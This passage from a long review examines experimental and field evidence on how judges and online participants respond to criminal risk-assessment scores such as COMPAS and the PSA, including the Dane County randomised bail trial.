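They argue that longer forms make such mistakes more likely, and that with over 100 questions, even a 1 per cent error rate could put multiple wrong entries on almost everyone's form. The 1 per cent rate is only an illustration, as they had no measured rate for COMPAS, and they overstate how many forms it would affect. If errors are independent, a 1 per cent rate across COMPAS's 137 questions would put at least one error on about 75 per cent of forms, and two or more on about 40 per cent. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different paper, the company equivant says that most of the 137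 items measure needs and do not enter the risk score. A table in the 2018 preprint by Rudin and colleagues lists 26 questionnaire items behind the violence score, which also uses two ages. On the same assumptions, about a quarter of violence scores would still depend on at least one wrong entry.

They did find some suspicious scores. One person in the Broward County data had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, but a violence score of 1. They argue that missing information might explain a score that looks too high but not one that looks too low, because the company says only age and age at first arrest can reduce the score. They infer that someone entered the person's record wrongly or left it out. But their own reconstruction of the formula suggests another explanation. If the formula gives little weight to criminal history, some older people with long records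 could get low scores even if every entry was correct.

A flawless form is no protection against an error in the formula itself, as happened in the Netherlands.

### Judges make similar errors without a score

Taking scores away would not leave judges with accurate estimates. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review experiments with written cases in which judges have neglected base rates, the same mistake that leads people to read "high risk" as "probable". Judges who set bail say they consider many factors, but a 1975 study found that they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Rudin and colleagues, who want courts to stop using COMPAS, concede that a judge's reasoning is also a black box.

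The most detailed evidence comes from Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who compared bail decisions with a machine learning model's predictions. These judges were legally required to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so they had less reason to depart from a forecast. Yet the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48 per cent. They tended to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. In simulations, following the model could have reduced misconduct, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct, but he used the same data, so his result does not independently confirm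 theirs.

Judges are likely to bring these habits to reading a risk score. A judge who gives too much weight to the current charge may also do so when reading a COMPAS score that leaves the charge out.

Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) reached a different result when they compared the PSA's recommendations with the decisions of judges who hadn't seen them. The recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' decisions and would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. Kleinberg's model was a research benchmark, whereas courts use the PSA, so judges may well predict less accurately than the best available model but more accurately than the tool they are given.

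## Laboratory experiments on following a risk score

Seeing a tool's risk score may not make a judge's predictions more accurate, even if the tool predicts better than the judge. Laboratory experiments test this by giving people the same cases with and without the score. In most of these experiments, researchers know how each real case turned out, so they can tell whether the score made people more accurate. The participants are usually members of the public who read short case descriptions online for a few dollars or pounds.

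### People improve but don't catch up with the tool

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, built a risk assessment tool from the records of 47,141 American felony defendants released before trial. About 30 per cent of them had violated the terms of their release, defined as missing court or being arrested again. The tool used five facts about each person, including age and earlier convictions, and its AUC of 0.67 is typical of pretrial tools.

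The researchers then hired 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read profiles of 25 defendants and estimated, in steps of 10 per cent, how likely each one was to commit a violation. Of the participants, 250 saw only the profiles, and the other 304 also saw the tool's prediction.

Participants earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy. The reward for each prediction was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 for a violation and 0 for none. Someone who predicted 30 per cent earned 0.91 if the defendant committed no violation and 0.51 if he did. This formula gives people the highest reward, on average, when they report what they believe.

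| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Participants with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Showing participants the score closed almost 60 per cent of the gap in rewards between unaided people and the tool, but fewer than a quarter of those who saw it earned more than its predictions would have earned.

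None of these rewards is impressive. If the defendants in the experiment had the same violation rate as the full dataset, someone who ignored the profiles and answered 30 per cent for every defendant would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than people earned with the tool's help.

Green and Chen also measured how far the score shifted people's estimates. On average, participants who saw it gave estimates 61 per cent of the way from the unaided group's estimate to the tool's. For example, if the unaided group put a defendant's risk at 40 per cent and the tool's estimate was 20 per cent, people who saw the score would typically answer about 28 per cent.

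Among participants who described how they had used the score, the ten who said they had simply followed it earned the most, an average of 0.81, and the nine who said they had ignored it earned the least, an average of 0.77. This doesn't show that judges should follow scores blindly, because the profiles contained only the tool's five facts plus race and gender. Without other records, such as a dismissal order, participants had almost nothing to add to the score.

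Participants were also bad at judging their own accuracy and the tool's. Those who were more confident in their predictions tended to be less accurate, and participants' ratings of the tool were unrelated to how well it had done on their 25 cases. Green and Chen take this as evidence against relying on judges to know when a score is wrong. But 25 cases are too few to assess a tool, even for someone who learns every outcome.

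### Different responses to Black and white defendants

When the tool's estimate of risk was lower than the unaided group's, the score moved people's estimates by about the same proportion for Black and white defendants. When it was higher, people moved 68 per cent of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54 per cent for white defendants.

This difference is small in percentage points. The score raised estimates by an average of 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. The gap was not statistically significant when the researchers compared defendants (p = 0.076). It was significant when they treated every prediction as a separate observation (p = 0.003), but that test probably overstates the evidence because each participant made 25 predictions.

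Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score more often for Black defendants (30 per cent of predictions) than for white defendants (22 per cent). They matched the score exactly in 40.8 per cent of predictions about each group, so an adherence rate would not have shown this difference.

Double-counting seems to explain much of this second pattern. Once Green and Chen controlled for other facts, race had no significant link to the direction of the departures. Participants tended to go above the score for people with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates. The tool had already counted these, and Black defendants had more of them on average. Race was still directly linked to how strongly a high score influenced participants.

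The score improved predictions for both groups, closing about 59 per cent of the gap in rewards for Black defendants and 60 per cent for white defendants. But people who saw the score still had a false positive rate of 18.3 per cent for Black defendants, about twice the 9.0 per cent for white defendants.

### How often people change their minds

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, found that people responded much less to advice. They recruited 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, and paid them a flat £2. Each participant read about 50 real defendants from Broward County and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a computer program's yes-or-no prediction, were told the program was right 68 per cent of the time, and answered again.

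Participants changed their answer in only 390 of 5,150 cases, or 7.6 per cent. Their accuracy rose from 60.2 to 61.6 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the program.

The 7.6 per cent figure understates the program's influence because participants already agreed with the program in 3,692 cases. They disagreed in the other 1,458 and switched to the program's answer in 340 of those, or 23 per cent.

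The counts in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' study suggest that advice had a stronger effect when the program predicted a new crime, although they conclude the opposite. Participants initially disagreed with 1,149 predictions of no new crime and only 309 predictions of a new crime, so they had far more opportunities to switch in the lenient direction. They switched in at most 23 per cent of those cases, compared with at least 25 per cent of the cases where they could switch in the harsher direction.

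The format of Grgić-Hlača's experiment may explain why its participants seem to have moved less than Green and Chen's. Someone who lowers an estimate from 70 to 60 per cent has moved towards the tool, but their answer to a yes-or-no question would stay the same. Grgić-Hlača's participants had also committed to a first answer, which they could still see when they answered again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the effect of advice in the laboratory as modest, which fits the yes-or-no experiment better than the one in which people moved most of the way to the score.

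### Moving towards a number without becoming more accurate

Vaccaro and Waldo ran two experiments with COMPAS scores. In the first, 225 people on Mechanical Turk read descriptions of 40 defendants from Broward County. They were paid $1, plus a $2 bonus if more than 65 per cent of their predictions were right. Those who saw no score were right 54.2 per cent of the time and those who saw the COMPAS score 51.0 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. COMPAS alone was right 65 per cent of the time.

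In the second experiment, they altered the scores. One group saw each defendant's COMPAS score lowered by three points, and the other saw it raised by three, within the limits of the scale. Participants then gave their own scores, which averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. (Vaccaro and Waldo call this a 42.3 per cent difference, but that figure divides the gap by the midpoint of the two averages. The lower average is 35 per cent below the higher one.)

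People can follow a score closely without predicting any better. Vaccaro and Waldo suggest that people and COMPAS already make similar predictions, so combining them adds little. If so, a score may mislead people when it is wrong, even if it doesn't noticeably improve their predictions when it is right.

The researchers attribute the second result to anchoring. But participants who trusted COMPAS would also have moved towards its score. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the same numbers from a source it had no reason to trust, such as a roll of dice.

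### Wrong outputs with the evidence in view

These experiments can't show over-reliance in the strict sense, because participants had little chance of knowing which predictions were wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), by contrast, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues gave participants evidence that contradicted the machine. They asked about guilt instead of future crime, so that witness statements could point clearly to one answer.

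In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged three cases: a homicide, a threat and a trespass. For each case, participants read seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, though two were somewhat ambiguous. A fictitious AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the system was, and they do not report offering a bonus for correct answers.

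Half the participants saw the AI's rating first and had to confirm it or change it to high, medium or low. They then gave their own final judgement. The other half gave their own judgement before seeing the rating. Agudo and colleagues modelled the first arrangement on RisCanvi, a tool in Catalan prisons whose users confirm or modify its ratings.

In the third case, 66.2 per cent of people who had not yet seen the wrong rating judged correctly, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who had. This is the largest effect in the experiment, and it shows how much a wrong rating can reduce accuracy even when the evidence against it is on the screen.

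The experiment does not show that judging first protects people from being misled by a wrong rating. Only 43.2 per cent of the people who had judged first gave the correct answer after seeing the wrong rating, and at least 17 of the 49 who had been right changed their answer. At the equivalent step, 34.2 per cent of the other group were correct, a difference that was not statistically significant.

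| With the wrong rating on the screen | Agreed with it | Chose "medium" | Agreed with the witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the rating first (76 people) | 15 | 35 | 26 |
| Judged first (74 people) | 10 | 32 | 32 |

The middle column can be calculated from the other two, since there were only three possible answers. Few participants adopted the wrong rating, but many more chose "medium", even though the witnesses all pointed the same way. An audit that measured only agreement with the machine would count 83 per cent of participants as having resisted the error, including those who chose "medium". In a real case, an official who chose "medium" might impose supervision on someone whose file gave no reason for it.

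The second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants and nine cases, three of them with wrong ratings. The researchers removed the ambiguous statements and let participants give their own estimate of the probability of guilt, from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, the average estimate was 18.1 among people who had not seen the wrong rating and 28.2 among those who had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the average was 79.8 for those who had not seen the wrong rating and 70.8 for those who had.

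A wrong rating moved people's judgments by nine or ten points, but on average they stayed on the correct side of the scale. Judging the cases before seeing the ratings again did not lastingly protect people from wrong ratings. Once the wrong ratings were shown, 31.3 per cent of those who had judged first got all three cases right, compared with 29.5 per cent of the others.

Correct ratings helped less consistently. In the first experiment, 63.2 per cent of people who had seen the two correct ratings got both cases right, compared with 35.1 per cent of people who had not. There was no significant difference in the second experiment, which used more cases and a finer scale.

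### Warnings

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the written warnings that Wisconsin's supreme court requires alongside COMPAS scores. In the study, 878 Americans with jury experience considered 50 past cases with known outcomes. According to Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, the warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely a new crime was, but not their bail decisions. Participants got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. The results were essentially the same when the warnings were in plain language, and when participants also learned that the predictions were not very accurate.

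One possible reason is that revising a risk estimate changes the decision only if the estimate crosses the threshold between release and detention. Someone who detains defendants whose estimated risk is above 50 per cent will detain at both 70 and 60 per cent. A general warning also applies equally to every score, so it doesn't help people identify the wrong ones.

Vaccaro and Waldo tested a shorter warning that COMPAS might disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk. People who saw the warning with the score were right 53.5 per cent of the time, not significantly different from the 51.0 per cent for those who saw the score alone. None of them mentioned the warning when they described how they had used the scores. A warning takes little time to read, but neither experiment suggests that it makes decisions more accurate.

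### Judging first and forced reflection

Making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's is a form of forced reflection, meant to stop them from accepting its output without thinking. The results are mixed. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, compared several ways of showing people a pretrial risk assessment. According to Agudo and colleagues, participants' predictions were most accurate when they gave their own estimate first and then revised it.

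Agudo and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who answered before seeing a wrong suggestion from an AI did better than those who saw it first, and were less likely to follow it. But answering first didn't eliminate automation bias.

These results are hard to reconcile with Agudo's, but the response scale may partly explain the difference. Someone who starts at 20 per cent, sees a score of 40 and settles on 30 has combined two sources of information, which will often improve a prediction if both are imperfect but useful. In the Agudo cases where the machine was wrong, its rating had no value, and a participant who compromised between their own rating and the machine's chose "medium", which counted as a mistake.

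Judging first also requires two judgements per case instead of one, and it may reduce accuracy if people then stick to their first answer. Grgić-Hlača's participants all judged first and were reluctant to follow the program, and their final answers were more than six percentage points less accurate than the program's.

Agudo and colleagues propose going further. A person would make the decision, the machine's output would then serve as a second opinion, and another person or a committee would resolve any disagreement. They did not test this arrangement. It would take more staff time, though only in disputed cases, and the committee would itself see the machine's output before deciding.

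Another option is to withhold some of the advice. In one large experiment, people made significantly better decisions when a program offered advice only where it was likely to help than when it always offered it. A court that did this would have to explain why some defendants had a score in their file and others didn't.

### Explanations

In Green and Chen's first experiment, participants raised their estimates because of convictions that the tool had already counted. Explaining how the score arose could address this error, since a breakdown would have shown them that the convictions were already included. Green and Chen suggest testing whether different explanations or training would reduce the problem.

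Evidence from other tasks may not transfer well to risk scores. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite work by Feng and Boyd-Graber on how explanations of a machine's advice can improve people's quiz answers. A quiz player may recognise a bad explanation because it conflicts with something he knows. But a judge who reads that a defendant's age raised the risk score can check the age, not whether this defendant will reoffend.

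### Pay, feedback and accountability

Students in Skitka's experiment followed fewer wrong instructions when they were held accountable for their accuracy. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues varied how mistakes affected participants' pay, with 20 people under each payment scheme, but did not require anyone to justify a decision.

In one scheme, participants gained 20p for each correct prediction and lost 20p for each wrong one. They responded to the program's advice in the same way as people on flat pay and were slightly less accurate (59.6 per cent against 61.6 per cent). The different result in Skitka's experiments makes sense if accountability works mainly by making people check, because her students had gauges to look at, whereas people reading a few facts about a defendant had nothing further to check.

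In two other schemes, one kind of mistake cost 50p and the other 10p. People who would lose more by missing a reoffender predicted new crimes 10.9 percentage points more often, even before they saw any advice. Those who would lose more by wrongly predicting a crime predicted new crimes 6.8 points less often. Neither group became more responsive to the program. This fits the earlier account of how fear of blame shifts a judge's threshold.

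Only payment for agreement with the program made people follow it more. The share of answers that people changed rose from 7.6 per cent to about 14 per cent under a weak version of this incentive and 15.5 per cent under a strong one. Accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent under the strong version, but only because the program was more accurate than the participants. The same payments would encourage people to follow a bad program.

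In a separate study, participants learned after every case whether the defendant had committed a new crime. This feedback made no detectable difference to how much they followed the program, even when it had been mostly right or mostly wrong in the early cases. Dietvorst's work on algorithm aversion would predict a loss of trust after many early errors. But each group had only 20 people, and the researchers had told them from the start that the program was wrong about a third of the time, so its mistakes may not have surprised them.

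### From online participants to officials

*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) acknowledges that people on crowdsourcing platforms are not representative of experts and that they make predictions instead of decisions. A score can change how much weight people give to risk as well as their estimate of it, and an experiment that asks only for predictions can't detect the change in weight. In an experiment on government loans, for example, seeing a risk assessment made participants more risk-averse and reduced the aid they granted by 8.3 per cent.

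Researchers disagree about how much the first difference matters. Agudo and colleagues defend their use of lay people by citing research in which professionals behaved similarly. Vaccaro and Waldo point to an older study in which a misleading asking price influenced estate agents' valuations almost as much as business students'. But experts are often more averse to algorithms than lay people. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues preferred lay participants partly because judges differ in experience and local norms. Random assignment would balance those differences too if enough judges took part, and experiments with practising judges have since become possible.

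The case files are also much thinner than real ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that participants receive only consistent, relevant facts, while judges also handle police reports, victim statements and other unstructured material. This could bias the results in either direction. A fuller file gives an official more chances to notice that a score is wrong, but also more irrelevant details that could sway the decision and more reason to rely on a one-page summary.

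Experiments that show people a number or a label may be a poor guide to how lawyers will use newer AI systems, which can give written reasons. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence from an experiment with law students that AI can make legal work more efficient. Lawyers could work more efficiently without catching more errors, and a fluent written argument might make a wrong answer either more persuasive or easier to check.

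The stakes and the length of the experiments are harder to make realistic. A careless participant loses a few pence, and the decisions send nobody to jail and attract no press coverage. Half of Green and Chen's participants took 12 minutes or less to read the instructions, assess all 25 defendants and complete the surveys. That leaves little time for the gradual decline in checking that Parasuraman and Manzey describe. Agudo's first group had seen only two correct ratings before seeing a wrong one, while a probation officer may have used the same tool for years.

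## Experiments with practising judges

The three experiments below tested how practising judges respond to risk scores. Two gave judges a hypothetical case and varied whether it included risk information. The third took place at real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a random selection of hearings had a score.

### One score, two defendants

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, asked 340 American judges with sentencing experience to sentence a fictional drug offender to probation, jail or prison. They chose a case in which either probation or incarceration was plausible. Each judge read one of four versions, chosen at random. In two versions the defendant was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and in the other two he was a computer technician with a degree.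 One of the two versions for each defendant included a risk assessment that put him at moderate to high risk. All other details were the same.

Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the probability that judges chose jail or prison:

| | Without risk information | With risk information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 points |
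| Richer defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 points |

The average probability for the two defendants is about 53 per cent with or without the risk information. In a study that didn't separate rich and poor defendants, the information would have appeared to have no effect.

Skeem and her co-authors think the reversal occurred because poverty affects perceptions of blame and risk in opposite ways. Without the risk information, judges may have felt that hardship partly excused the labourer but that the technician had little excuse. The information may have made them think about future crime, and poverty looks like a reason to expect more of it.

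This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the results better than anchoring does. Most judges would presumably consider a technician with a degree fairly low risk. If they had moved towards the score, a moderate-to-high rating should have made them harsher on him, but they became more lenient.

The direction of the result is more certain than its size. If the four groups were about equal, each had about 85 judges, and the 30.5-point difference between the two changes has a margin of error of about 21 points either way. The researchers had also tentatively predicted that the risk information would not alter the effect of wealth, so another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. They warn that the effect is probably weaker in a real courtroom and may not extend to other crimes or to low-risk defendants.

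### A risk rating for an adolescent

*What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments* (Jonnson and Viljoen, 2020) reports a similar experiment about a boy who had pleaded guilty to theft. Half the versions of the case described a boy with many risk factors, including past violence and suspected gang ties. The others described a boy who was committed to school and sorry for what he had done. Some judges also read that an "empirically supported" tool had rated him high-risk or low-risk, in line with the description.

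The rating made little difference to where judges would place the high-risk boy. With it, 56.0 per cent recommended a group home or custody, compared with 48.8 per cent without it. It seemed to matter more for treatment, as 96.0 per cent recommended an intensive programme with the rating and 78.6 per cent without it. However, the rating's effect on how judges matched programmes to risk was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062). Judges did agree with each other significantly more about the high-risk boy's programme when they had the rating.

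The rating also had no significant effect on judges' impressions of the boy, such as whether he could be rehabilitated. This should mildly reassure critics who fear that a "high-risk" label makes judges see a young person as beyond help. But the experiment included only 139 judges, and fewer than 7 per cent of those invited to the wider study gave usable answers. Because the rating always matched the description, the experiment couldn't show whether judges would follow a rating that contradicted the rest of the file.

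### Real hearings in Dane County

At the first hearing after an arrest in Dane County, a court commissioner chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit for release, and cash bail, which requires the person to deposit a set amount first. This choice doesn't settle who stays in jail, because some people pay the bail, and others with a signature bond are kept in jail for another authority, such as immigration.

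The county began using the PSA in 2017 and agreed to let Harvard's Access to Justice Lab test it. The Lab's report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), describes how commissioners received a paper printout in about half of the hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The printout showed the scores and a recommendation from the county's own decision table. Only even-numbered cases had the printout, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025). The Lab's researchers then tracked missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests.

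Around the time of the trial, Dane County also shortened the wait between arrest and hearing and made text-message reminders of court dates more widely available. A comparison of the years before and after the PSA was introduced would have mixed the effects of these changes with the effect of the tool. The trial avoided this problem because the changes affected hearings with and without a printout alike.

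The trial did not isolate the commissioner's own response to the score, though. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, note that the prosecutor and defence lawyer also had access to the PSA in the hearings with a printout. A commissioner who placed no special trust in the printout might therefore still have changed a decision because a lawyer used the score in an argument.

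### Measuring errors that nobody can see

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial's interim data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They considered two kinds of error. A missed arrest occurs when someone gets a signature bond and police arrest them again. A needless cash bail occurs when someone has to post bail but would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. The records show every missed arrest but can't show which cash bails were needless, because nobody knows what those people would have done on a signature bond.

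Random assignment makes it possible to measure the change in needless cash bails without knowing how many there were. Suppose 1,000 hearings without the score and 1,000 with it had these results:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 140 | 130 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 560 | 550 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 320 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, about the same number in each would stay out of trouble if everyone got a signature bond. Without the score, 560 of these people got a signature bond and the rest got a needless cash bail. With the score, 550 got a signature bond, so the score led to 10 more needless cash bails, however many such people each group had. It also prevented 10 missed arrests, so the total number of errors stayed the same.

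Whether this would be an improvement depends on how bad each error is. If a needless cash bail is ℓ times as bad as a missed arrest, the total harm is the number of missed arrests plus ℓ times the number of needless cash bails. In the example, the score reduces harm if ℓ is less than 1 and increases it if ℓ is more than 1.

The method assumes that the score affects new arrests only through the bail decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that this assumption would fail if a commissioner told someone about the recommendation and this changed how the person behaved. Commissioners did sometimes mention the PSA aloud, as in a hearing described below. It seems unlikely that this prevented many new arrests, but the trial can't rule that out.

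Commissioners made the decision in every hearing, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how the PSA alone would have performed. When the PSA and the commissioner agree, their errors are the same, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. Suppose that in 1,000 hearings, commissioners give signature bonds to 200 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail. Police arrest 50 of them again but not the other 150. Following the PSA would have avoided 50 errors and added 150, for a net increase of 100.

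Suppose commissioners also set cash bail for 60 people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how many of them would have faced a new arrest if released on a signature bond. If none would have, the PSA would have avoided 60 errors, and if all would have, it would have made 60 more. The PSA alone would therefore have made at least 40 and at most 160 more errors than the commissioners.

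### What the score changed

When the commissioner hadn't seen the PSA's recommendation, the decision still matched it in almost 70 per cent of cases. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but most of that agreement would have occurred anyway.

Showing the recommendation reduced the number of disagreements by a little under a fifth. This is close to the result for Grgić-Hlača's lay participants, who switched to the program's answer in 23 per cent of disagreements. The two experiments differ in many ways, but this comparison gives no reason to think that officials at work defer much more than people online.

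The score had no significant effect on missed arrests, needless cash bails or the total number of errors. This held for men and women, and for white and non-white people. The researchers also found no clear sign that commissioners became better at telling which recommendations to override.

The trial could rule out a large improvement more easily than a small one. If the score changed only 5.6 per cent of decisions, the error rate could have fallen by at most 5.6 percentage points, even if every change was a correction. Even a simple comparison of arrest rates near 25 per cent between two groups of about 945 people has a margin of error of almost four percentage points either way.

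Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of the method, because they had only about 40 per cent of the trial's cases. The Lab's final report, by Griffin and colleagues, covers the whole trial and reaches a similar conclusion. It gives the decisions for people with a new-arrest score of 5, the same score as the man with the stolen car:

| | Score not available | Score available |
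|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

This 13-point drop in signature bonds is noticeable, but people with low scores tended to get more lenient decisions when the score was available, so the effects partly cancelled out in the overall figures. The score had no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. New arrests occurred in 28 per cent of cases with the score and 27 per cent without it.

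Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the PSA may have been poor at telling high-risk people from low-risk people in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Second, the type of bail may have had little effect. They estimate that it affected whether people missed court or committed new crimes for only about 5 per cent of those arrested. If so, even a perfect score could have prevented very little misconduct by changing bail decisions.

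The second reason also complicates the way Ben-Michael and colleagues count errors. They treat cash bail as correct for anyone who would have been arrested again on a signature bond, even if that person would have paid the bail and committed the same new crime. They acknowledge that their measure covers only outcomes on a signature bond, and that measuring the effect of both options would require stronger assumptions.

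### The tool on its own

Following the PSA's recommendations alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bails than the commissioners' decisions did, generally with no significant difference in missed arrests.

The result for total errors is less certain than the article's summary implies. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that human decisions are preferable when the two kinds of error are about equally bad. But for the whole sample, this is statistically clear only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed arrest. With equal weights, the overall comparison was inconclusive, although the PSA made significantly more errors than the commissioners for non-white people. The researchers tested ratios of the first harm to the second from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA was clearly better.

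The harshness may come more from the county's decision table than from the PSA formula, so the trial doesn't show that the PSA would be too harsh in a county with different rules.

The researchers also looked for when showing the score would help most. The best rule they found was to show it only when a person had a violence flag and relatively high scores for both missing court and a new arrest. This would have reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

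They then gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It would also have imposed needless cash bail far more often than the commissioners did. The test was limited because it used only one model and gave it only the PSA's inputs. A newer model that could read the whole case file might do better or worse.

### Would commissioners respond differently if every case had a score?

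The trial's analysis assumes that a printout in one case doesn't affect decisions in others. Raji and Liu doubt this because people like to be consistent. A commissioner who sees the score in only half of the cases might ignore it to treat everyone alike, or might learn how the PSA tends to rate people and apply this to cases without a printout. Either would make decisions with and without the score more similar, so the trial would underestimate the score's influence.

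In one of their models, a judge who disagrees with the tool is more likely to follow it when a larger share of cases have a score. Suppose the judge follows it in 30 per cent of disagreements when half of all cases have a score, and in 50 per cent when all of them do. If following every recommendation would raise the cash bail rate by 10 percentage points, a trial that scored half of the cases would show a rate 3 points higher in those cases, but scoring every case would raise the rate by 5 points.

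They also describe a version with a threshold, in which a judge ignores the score until it appears in enough cases. If the threshold were 60 per cent, a trial that showed the score in half of cases would find no effect, even though the judge would follow every recommendation once all cases had one.

A trial can also overestimate a tool's influence. For example, judges may have limited capacity to respond to "high-risk" results and pay less attention to each one as they see more. Scoring every case would then weaken their response to each result.

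Raji and Liu simulated these possibilities with the Dane County data. Changing how many of each judge's cases had a score altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, but had little impact for white men. The simulations show how much the trial's design could matter if judges behave as the models assume, but they are not evidence that judges do.

An earlier analysis of the trial tested whether the order of cases affected decisions and found no significant evidence that it did. Raji and Liu reply that this test can't detect the problem, because half the cases have a score whatever order they come in.

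One proposed design would show the score to some judges in all their cases and to others in none. This would work only with many judges, because otherwise a difference between the groups might just reflect which judges were already stricter. Another option would be to vary, over several months, the share of each judge's cases that come with a score.

Raji and Liu state that only one judge took part, in which case Dane County could not have used the first design. Ben-Michael and colleagues also write of "the same human judge" in both groups, but the final report refers to several commissioners. Either way, the evidence comes from very few people in one county. The 1,891 cases can give a fairly precise picture of how those people responded, but not of how much judges differ, and a judge elsewhere might follow almost every recommendation or ignore them all.

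In Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, a county official announced that staff would print the PSA for every eligible person in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final report. That left no comparison group, so any later change in how commissioners used the score would be hard to separate from other changes in the county.

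### Trials in other places

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the Dane County study the first randomised field trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. The Access to Justice Lab has planned others. A document published by Bleeding Heartland (2019), an Iowa politics website, describes a trial of the PSA in Polk and Linn Counties, with two years of random assignment and two more of follow-up. In 2024 the Lab said it was pursuing PSA trials in other jurisdictions and would combine their results with Dane County's. The combined results could show whether the PSA's weak predictions and bail's small effect were specific to Dane County.

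There is much less evidence from judges outside the United States. Only three of the judges in Jonnson and Viljoen's study worked in Canada. Jonnson and Viljoen also discuss a Dutch study by van Wingerden and colleagues, which found that both low-risk and high-risk defendants received less restrictive sentences when the court had a risk assessment report. The Dutch researchers suggested that the reports gave judges more information about personal circumstances that could justify leniency. But they did not assign the reports at random, so defendants with a report may have differed from those without one in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

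### Over-reliance in a single case

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that the available evidence, including this trial, does not suggest over-reliance. That is a reasonable conclusion about large average effects, but individual commissioners could still have relied on the score too much in some cases. Suppose the PSA changed 56 decisions in 1,000 hearings, correcting 28 errors and causing 28 new ones. The error rate would stay the same, but 28 people would have received a worse decision because of the tool.

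A risk score can settle a case, as it did at a bail hearing in May 2018. The defendant had missed a court date and had three pending misdemeanour cases, in one of which prosecutors accused him of beating his fiancée. The prosecution asked for $300 cash bail, but the PSA recommended a signature bond without conditions. Commissioner Brian Asmus called it "a close call" and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", according to Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail*.

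PBS Wisconsin reports that the man came to court two months later with no new crimes on his record, but broke his promise that October. Neither fact shows whether Asmus was right to follow the recommendation. In a close call, deferring to the tool is reasonable unless the file gives a good reason to think the tool is wrong.

The Dane County data can't show whether a file contained such a reason, because they include the PSA's inputs and the outcomes but not everything the commissioner read and heard. Researchers could test this more directly by giving judges a file that contradicts the score, such as one with an order dismissing a charge that the PSA report still counts as pending. Some judges would see the file with the faulty report, and others would see it without any score. If the first group set cash bail more often, the difference would measure how much a score can mislead judges who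 have the correction in front of them.

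## Court records before and after scores were introduced

Virginia and Kentucky changed how judges statewide use risk scores, without a randomised trial like Dane County's. Their court records cover many more judges and cases than the experiments do, but nobody observes what a jailed person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because only the people judges selected for release have an outcome, or label, in the data.

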